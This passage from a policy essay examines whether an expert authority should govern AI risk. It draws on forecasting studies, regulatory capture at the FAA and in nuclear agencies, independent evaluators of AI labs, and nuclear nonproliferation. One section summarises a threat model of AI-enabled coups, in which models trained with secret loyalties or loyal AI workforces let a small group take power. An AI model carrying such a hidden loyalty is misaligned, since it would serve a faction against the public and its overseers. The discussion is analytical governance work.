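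Members of the public predict less accurately than experts. In the 2022 tournament, the typical member of a sample of the educated public would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. The public also tends to expect slower AI progress than experts do, and experts have themselves underestimated its pace. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on a set of research-level mathematics problems by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

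None of these studies gives a separate score for legislators. Legislators probably don't forecast technology better than specialists do, but instead of making their own forecasts, they can read the same ones as an expert agency and compare them with other people's.

Prediction markets have the advantage that people lose money when they are wrong. This works for elections and interest rates, but few people would bet on the collapse of civilisation, because they could not expect to collect their winnings. AI systems may soon forecast better than either people or markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepts developers' claims that their systems already beat prediction markets by wide margins. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a less favourable assessment, reporting that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in a series of live contests.

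Very simple rules have been the strongest competition for expert forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted current trends would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Neither helps predict the first attack of its kind, and the no-change rule will always predict that there won't be one.

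So experts are worth consulting, and on AI they have been less wrong than the public. But this supports only listening to their advice, which, as Tucker points out, does not require giving them the final say.

### What mistakes cost

Overconfidence can lead people to miss real threats as well as to see false ones. Pelopidas mentions two intelligence failures that other scholars have blamed on both overestimating what can be known and looking for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that weren't there. In 1973 Israel failed to anticipate the attack that began the Yom Kippur War.

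Underestimating the danger from AI in biology could lead to a great many deaths. In the 2025 study, safeguards lowered the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That saves an average of 850 lives a year if an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and 85,000 if it would kill ten million. But overestimating the danger can also lead to deaths. Suppose the same safeguards slow medical research so much that 500 people a year die for lack of new treatments. If an epidemic would kill 100,000, the safeguards still save more lives than they lose on those figures. After the laboratory trial, however, the median forecaster in the follow-up put the whole risk at only 0.2%. Even perfect safeguards would then save an average of at most 200 lives a year, fewer than the 500 lost to slower research.

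### Habits that improve judgement

Experts should write down their forecasts, with probabilities and dates, before the outcome is known. Many of Tetlock's experts later remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and people who think they were right have little reason to change their methods.

An agency could then score its experts against the simple rules and stop relying on those who repeatedly do worse than a straight-line extrapolation. Pooling forecasts takes little effort and helps a lot. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though no more accurate than extending current trends. Pooling also can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

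Experiments can reduce disagreement among experts where argument has failed. After participants in the follow-up learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk spanned a much narrower range. Conformity may explain some of this narrowing. Only 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

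Outside review is the best protection against shared assumptions, but only if the reviewers don't depend on the agency for money or access. Pelopidas wants policymakers to ask experts for accurate facts, an honest account of what nobody can know, and more challenges to what everyone assumes. An AI agency could pay outsiders to find and test its equivalent of the mistaken assumption about the second lithium isotope, which might be a belief that novices can't get past some step in the laboratory.

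Governments can also write laws that depend less on forecasts. A law that began to guard against AI virology help in 2030, when experts expected it to arrive, would have come five years late. A rule could instead take effect when a model passes a certain test, though somebody has to choose the test. The virology test would have triggered the rule in April 2025, but the trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices. It might make sense for the test to trigger a mild measure, such as closer screening of DNA orders, and for anything harsher to depend on the results of a laboratory trial. But trials are slow, and the results of the one that ended in August 2025 came out in 2026, after developers had released newer models.

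## Capture by industry and abuse by governments

Companies and governments could both benefit from choosing the test that triggers a restriction on AI models. A company would like a test that its own models pass easily, or one that smaller rivals can't afford to take. An official might want to use the restriction against a critic, or to keep a powerful model for the government. Opponents of an expert authority usually worry about either industry capture or government abuse, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

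### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want because they want it more than anyone else does. Suppose a rule lets three companies charge each of a country's 330 million people an extra dollar a year. Each company gains $110 million a year, which makes it worth spending millions on lobbyists, while each customer loses too little to spend an afternoon fighting the rule.

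The regulator also has to learn how the industry's products work from the companies, which know them best. The companies can answer every question truthfully and still steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Officials who spend years with a company's engineers may come to think like them, and some hope for a better-paid job there. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this has to be corrupt. Innovation in AI is fast, the companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely under these conditions.

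An agency that does what a company wants may be right to do so, though. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser must say what the public interest requires and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Stigler had stressed rules that keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry may also use its influence to weaken rules.

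### The 737 MAX

For decades the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers' own engineers check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, a new version of its 737.

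The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The original design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it believed the software would operate only in rare conditions.

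In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. The FAA then estimated that without a software fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on one. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Delegation had worked well before. From February 2009 until the MAX crashes, only one passenger died in accidents on the larger US passenger airlines. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than any inspector, and their employers lose heavily from a crash. Investigators from a separate agency examine each accident and publish what they find, so the same mistake seldom causes a second fatal accident. But this system relies on lessons from past crashes, so it gives less protection against a new kind of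 fault. It also depends on engineers feeling free to report bad news. In a 2016 survey of Boeing engineers who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test. Hardly anyone disputes what the public interest required, and the industry had lobbied for more delegation, which Congress granted weeks before the first crash. But the FAA also delegated because it lacked staff, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. Deceiving an agency is different from capturing it, although an agency with more engineers of its own would have been harder to deceive. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work and limited delegation for critical new features.

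An authority over AI misuse would depend on companies at least as heavily, and a company might never find out that its model had helped a stranger make a pathogen.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The main study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates most of the current laws. It draws on interviews with 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies decide which problems and measurements policymakers talk about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how well each method works.

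Public debate at the time was mostly about whether large companies wanted licences that would shut out small ones, which Howard also fears. The interviewees worried more that capture would produce weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who opposed strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. After the November midterms, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done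 well.

So the side with the larger budget didn't win, at least this time. But Anthropic is also part of the industry, and strict rules would cost it less than a rival that had done little safety work. Whether its donation is an attempt at capture depends on whether strict rules are in the public interest, which the two sides dispute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that groups outside the AI industry, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, will also press a central regulator to protect them from competition with AI.

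### Who pays the evaluators

Few officials can test a frontier model themselves, so oversight depends heavily on outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic started this arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

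*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND paid for by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

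METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please wouldn't have published either finding. But neither was serious enough to stop a release, so nobody knows what would happen if METR found a problem that was.

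Readers also can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what the public can miss. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

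A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full text and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A limited mandate requires elected bodies to judge the experts, but here a private company decided how much of the evidence the committee could see.

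OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That would make it hard for Apollo to report a worried engineer's warning, the kind of information the FAA needed from Boeing.

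The companies also want to write common standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three plan to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), names METR's founder as a possible scientific adviser. Some in the industry fear that the body will shut out developers of open-weight models.

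### When the gatekeepers use the controls themselves

Even a fully independent authority could be dangerous, because the people who control access to powerful AI could use it to take or keep power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and it fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group may need almost no one else's help.

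They identify three things that would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders might replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might train a model with a secret loyalty and let others deploy it widely, even in the army. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the models that are best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs a thousand people to keep quiet, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The plot then has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the thousand people to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Having more people involved therefore makes a country safer from such plots, whereas having more people able to misuse AI makes it less safe.

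Current models can't replace an army, and Hadshar told the podcast host Qureshi that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. But an authority built to prevent misuse would probably last for decades, and it would have the exclusive access that is dangerous according to this argument. Hadshar also concedes that government oversight of AI companies may only move the danger, because it makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position.

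The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is much less dramatic, but it has already happened. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Claims Journal (2026) reports that by May, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had both outlined a six-month period for the government to stop using Anthropic's tools.

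In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

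A government may choose its suppliers, and no army wants a weapon that the manufacturer can switch off. On that view, the Pentagon could reasonably have bought from another company. But declaring a company a security risk harms it much more than ending a contract does, and the Californian court concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for what it had said. The majority's reasoning also conflicts with a safeguard against coups, because a manufacturer that can make its model refuse an illegal order can stop a tyrant as well as a legitimate commander.

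Officials can also get what they want from companies without using their powers. Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In late September their leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and the next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the companies. Austin argues that this lets the administration approve cooperation it likes while remaining able to use antitrust law against any slowdown it opposes.

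### Which remedies would help

Many people propose separating the promotion of an industry from its regulation, usually citing the US Atomic Energy Commission, which did both. Separation would help with AI, since an official at the Federal Trade Commission said of the race for superintelligence, "We need to win this SI race absolutely." But aviation shows that separation isn't enough. Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's main duties in 1996, long before the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. A separate agency still needs engineers who can check a company's answers.

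The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco industry and calls for binding rules on contacts between governments and companies. Officials could easily publish a record of each meeting. It would be harder to keep companies at a distance. Health ministries can study tobacco without the manufacturers' help, but regulators need the developer's help to study an unreleased model.

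Publishing evidence works against both dangers, since it exposes lenient regulators as well as vindictive ones. The US government does rather badly at this. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from companies too small to be among the government's usual partners. Some details of hacking and biology have to stay secret, but a survey of how much time AI saves a company's researchers is a commercial secret at most. A law could entitle a legislative committee to see the full evidence in private, so that companies couldn't refuse as Anthropic did.

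The value of rival evaluators depends on who chooses them. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the model needs approval from all three, it gets through 0.8% of the time. If the developer needs only one approval and can try all three, it gets through 49% of the time. Requiring all three approvals also blocks more safe models. If each evaluator wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, 27% of safe models are blocked. Laws that rely on private evaluators should stop developers from picking their own, or at least make them disclose every evaluator they approached.

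Government evaluators also need a rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers, which would protect them from the companies' influence. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they wouldn't be the best judges of a company in a dispute with the department. It would be safer to have two assessors, one that isn't paid by the department and one that isn't paid by the companies.

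A right of appeal gives companies some protection from officials, but appeals are slow, and a company can lose its customers while it waits. It gives the public much less protection from companies, because only a refused applicant has a reason to appeal. Boeing, for example, would never have challenged the approval of the MAX. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from early 2026 in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for a new model might not appear to meet its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, two outside critics disagreed, and no independent body could settle the matter before release. Letting outsiders challenge an approval would fill this gap, though competitors might use such challenges to delay one another.

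### Whether openness escapes capture

Howard would have no licences, so that there is nothing to capture. If anyone can download a model, no official can withhold it from a critic and no company can keep it for itself. Outsiders can also study the weights for signs of a secret loyalty, though they may not find one. These are real advantages in guarding against a coup, and they count against giving one authority control of all the best models.

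But companies can also lobby against rules, as the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private AI regulator, 李 reports, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. They may have been right about the regulator, but neither was neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on and Meta had long published its models' weights.

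Open weights also don't give everyone equal power, because a government or company with a million chips can run vastly more copies of a model than a citizen with one. Chips would matter more than access to the weights for a plan that needs a large AI workforce, such as replacing a civil service. But a lone attacker who needs only one good answer about a virus can get it with very few chips. Publishing a model therefore does more to enable dispersed misuse than to help people resist a coup.

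## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best case for guardians, and nuclear technology has the longest record of experts controlling something that could kill millions. That record should be judged separately on whether control prevented harm and on whether the people in charge had a right to their power.

### The plan for a world authority

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its scientists expected other countries to build them within years. The State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, supplied many of the group's ideas. The other three members were business executives.

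In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected a scheme in which each country would run its own nuclear plants and inspectors would check them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions as well as its machinery. They also doubted that able scientists would want careers as inspectors.

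*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and keep surveying for new ones. It would also run the plants that produced bomb material, and would license countries to do safer work, such as research with small reactors. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

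President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added a rule that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, and it expected the United States and its friends to dominate the authority. It blocked the plan and tested a bomb in August 1949.

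So the boldest scheme for technical control was never tried. Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but Stalin would probably have refused the original too, because it would have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines. The consultants found a clever way to tell peaceful work from military work, but they couldn't solve the problem of who gives up an advantage first, and more technical knowledge wouldn't have helped. A country that leads in AI and a rival that wants to catch up would face the same problem.

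### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the bomb programme from the army. The president appointed its five civilian members, the Senate confirmed them and a joint committee of Congress oversaw them. The commission's mandate was formally limited, but few outsiders could tell how it was using that mandate, because the law treated information about making nuclear weapons as "born secret", even if somebody worked it out from public sources.

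Secrecy didn't keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had already given Soviet agents details of the bomb's design. Secrecy was more effective at keeping Americans from judging the commission's work.

In 1949 a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Truman overruled them, as an elected president may do under a limited mandate. But in 1954 the commission treated Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the weapon as a reason to distrust him. The case against him had some basis, since he had had communist friends and had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. A hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one.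 Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. The US Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

A government that punishes an adviser for unwelcome advice will hear less of it. The AEC also shows that an expert body needn't be run by experts. Its chairman in 1954, Lewis Strauss, was a banker whose power came more from access to secrets than from scientific knowledge.

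The commission both tested bombs and told the public whether the tests were safe. It began testing in Nevada in 1951. After Kodak complained that fallout was fogging its film, the commission agreed to warn film manufacturers before tests. It gave dairy farmers and parents no comparable warning, although scientists learned during the 1950s that radioactive iodine settled on grass, passed into milk and collected in children's thyroids. Estimates based on a 1997 National Cancer Institute study put the eventual number of extra thyroid cancers between 11,000 and 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer, but the tests still did a great deal of harm to people the commission was supposed to protect.

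The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* explains that from 1954 the law also required the AEC both to encourage the nuclear power industry and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to regulate without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. Although this estimate was not a military secret, the commission didn't release their work until 1973.

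By then even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the two duties. Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the successor agencies, record that in October 1974 President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency research and development.

The AEC was very effective at its main task of building weapons, and the American arsenal grew from about a dozen bombs to more than 30,000 in 20 years. No accident at a commercial reactor killed a member of the public while the AEC existed. It dealt badly with harms from its own activities, which it had the least reason to look for. As for legitimacy, Congress had properly authorised the AEC but couldn't supervise it well, and the joint committee meant to do so became one of the industry's keenest supporters. Congress did eventually revoke the AEC's mandate, though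 this took 28 years.

### Fukushima

Japan kept the arrangement that the United States had abandoned. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese parliament appointed its first independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission's 2012 report called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the regulators never made the company fix this. In the 1990s, another official safety body had decided that plants didn't need to prepare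 for a long power failure, and had asked the operators to write the justification.

The Fukushima disaster fits Carpenter and Moss's strict test of capture better than the 737 MAX does. The public interest was clear, policy moved away from it, and the industry had pressed for that result. The necessary expertise was available. Government seismologists had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could strike that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated a possible height of 15.7 metres, slightly higher than the tsunami that struck in 2011, but the company asked for more study.

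Kurokawa's preface to the English version also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that blaming a culture excuses the officials responsible. They had a point, since the AEC had similar faults in the United States, which is rarely considered too deferential. Japan has since moved safety regulation to a new body outside the industry ministry.

The inquiry is a good example of how elected representatives can judge experts. The commission could demand documents, and it questioned officials and executives in public. But it was investigating a wrecked power station, and a failure of AI oversight may leave no such evidence.

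### States decide, inspectors verify

The world eventually adopted the system that Lilienthal's group had rejected, in which countries have their own nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the countries with weapons promise to pursue disarmament.

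The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. A country declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. For highly enriched uranium, they use a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need. If the figures don't match, the inspectors report this, but they can't punish anyone. A board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and only the Security Council can impose penalties on behalf of the whole UN.

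In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states with an estimated 12,187 warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Of the more than 180 countries that joined as states without nuclear weapons, only North Korea is known to have gone on to build one. The treaty doesn't fully explain this record, because countries that wanted a bomb had a reason not to join. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon.

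The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and correctly found it in order. After the war they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly at the site they had been visiting, in buildings they hadn't been entitled to enter. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples there. In March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, inspectors correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

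IAEA inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear program until bombing began in June 2025. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but an Israeli and American bombing campaign started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November report showing that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

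The IAEA (2026) said in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60%, so it contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is over ten times the amount the agency thinks might be enough for a bomb, and Iran could make the uranium bomb-grade with a little more enrichment.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both have vetoes on the council, it is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), Iran argues that inspectors' findings could reach the United States, which sits on the board,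 and help the US plan more bombing. The European Union responds in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that a country can't suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out.

Iran's argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it isn't absurd, because a board member has bombed the sites. Inspectors need countries to trust that they aren't gathering targets for air strikes. AI inspectors would need similar trust, because a company or country that opens its data centres to them also risks revealing valuable secrets.

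The Non-Proliferation Treaty's legitimacy rests mainly on consent, since each of its 191 parties chose to join. Its weakness is that it lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to the rest, in exchange for a promise to disarm that they show little sign of keeping. In May 2026 the parties' five-yearly conference ended without agreement for the third time running. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries will keep their commitments regardless. A treaty that let only two or three countries keep the best AI models would invite the same complaint.

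The treaty's record supports the claim that some dangers need control at the source. It gives much less support to the other two steps towards expert rule, because governments divide control among themselves and experts have never had the final say over any government.

### Inherent and chosen conflicts with democracy

The treaty leaves each nuclear-armed country to decide how to control its weapons, and in practice one person usually controls them. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts President Nixon's boast in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead.

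In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren asks how much of the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy is unavoidable. Some of it comes from the weapons themselves. A nuclear war could be over in minutes and needs very few people to fight it, so citizens can't stop it by refusing to enlist or work. It could also destroy the courts and parliaments that would hold the leaders to account, and it would harm people all over the world, most of whom have no vote in the country that starts it.

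Other conflicts come from choices about strategy. The usual argument for giving a president sole authority is that enemy missiles might destroy the government before it could reply, but this doesn't apply to a country deciding whether to strike first. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult some legislators. Even retaliation can wait if the weapons will survive an attack, for example on submarines, and India plans on a delayed response.

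Deterrence also encourages leaders to hide their intentions. If most voters want to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out, no candidate can promise them this, because the promise would ruin the threat. Van Buuren thinks a country might rely on the mere existence of its weapons to deter attackers, and could then debate its policy openly, but admits that voters would find this hard to accept with confidence.

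Similarly, secrecy tends to spread because nobody knows how much is enough. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time most of the decision-makers are dead. Van Buuren would keep technical details of weapons secret but publish much more about their costs, accidents and risks.

The argument about harm to foreigners seems too broad, because it would also make national decisions about carbon emissions or interest rates undemocratic. The distinction between inherent and chosen conflicts is more useful. Officials deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model normally have days or weeks, like a president considering a first strike, so they don't need to leave the decision to one person for the sake of speed. This is true even of publishing a model's weights, which is as irreversible as a missile launch. Much of the secrecy would also be a choice,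 because a regulator can publicly explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risk without revealing dangerous techniques.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Nuclear control has succeeded in large part because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is hard to make. Producing even 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes a plant beyond the means of almost any private group. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, and the comparison holds in some respects.

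| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | States and a few licensed firms | A few firms with rare equipment |
| Who holds it | Mostly states | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian uses of the dangerous grade | Few | Very many |
| Amount a dangerous project needs | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as methods improve |
| What the project produces | A bomb, which destroys itself in use | A model, which anyone who has the file can copy |

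AI and nuclear technology are most alike in production. The factories that make the most advanced chips all depend on machines from one Dutch company. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, much as Lilienthal's group wanted to control uranium from the mine onwards.

Large data centres may be easier to find than secret enrichment plants. Centrifuges use little electricity and fit inside a mountain, where Iran put one of its plants, while the computers that train a leading model can use as much power as a city. As Iraq showed, inspectors would still need the right to visit undeclared sites.

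After that, AI resembles nuclear technology less. Very few civilian projects need bomb-grade uranium, so an unexplained stock of it is alarming in itself, whereas a warehouse full of AI chips usually belongs to an ordinary business. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, and even then, the same training run can produce a model that helps design both vaccines and pathogens. This difficulty in separating peaceful from dangerous work made the consultants of 1946 give up on inspection. They proposed that an international body own everything dangerous, which for AI would now mean taking over the main assets of some of the world's richest companies.

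The amount of computing needed for a given AI ability also changes, whereas a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, allowing for some improvements in design. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors might then have to visit hundreds of times as many places.

The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Somebody who stole all 440 kilograms of Iran's missing uranium could make about ten bombs before it ran out, but copying a model's weights uses up nothing. The IAEA can hope to find the uranium and weigh it again, but no inspector could certify that a file had only one copy. Counting chips can therefore help control who trains the most capable models, but it does little to stop a lone attacker who has a leaked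 copy.

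## Biology and chemistry

Pathogens, like model weights and unlike uranium, can be copied, so someone who steals a single vial can grow as much as they want. Scientists in thousands of university, company and government laboratories also know how to alter microbes. Biology is therefore the closest precedent for a dangerous capability that many people hold.

### How biologists regulated themselves

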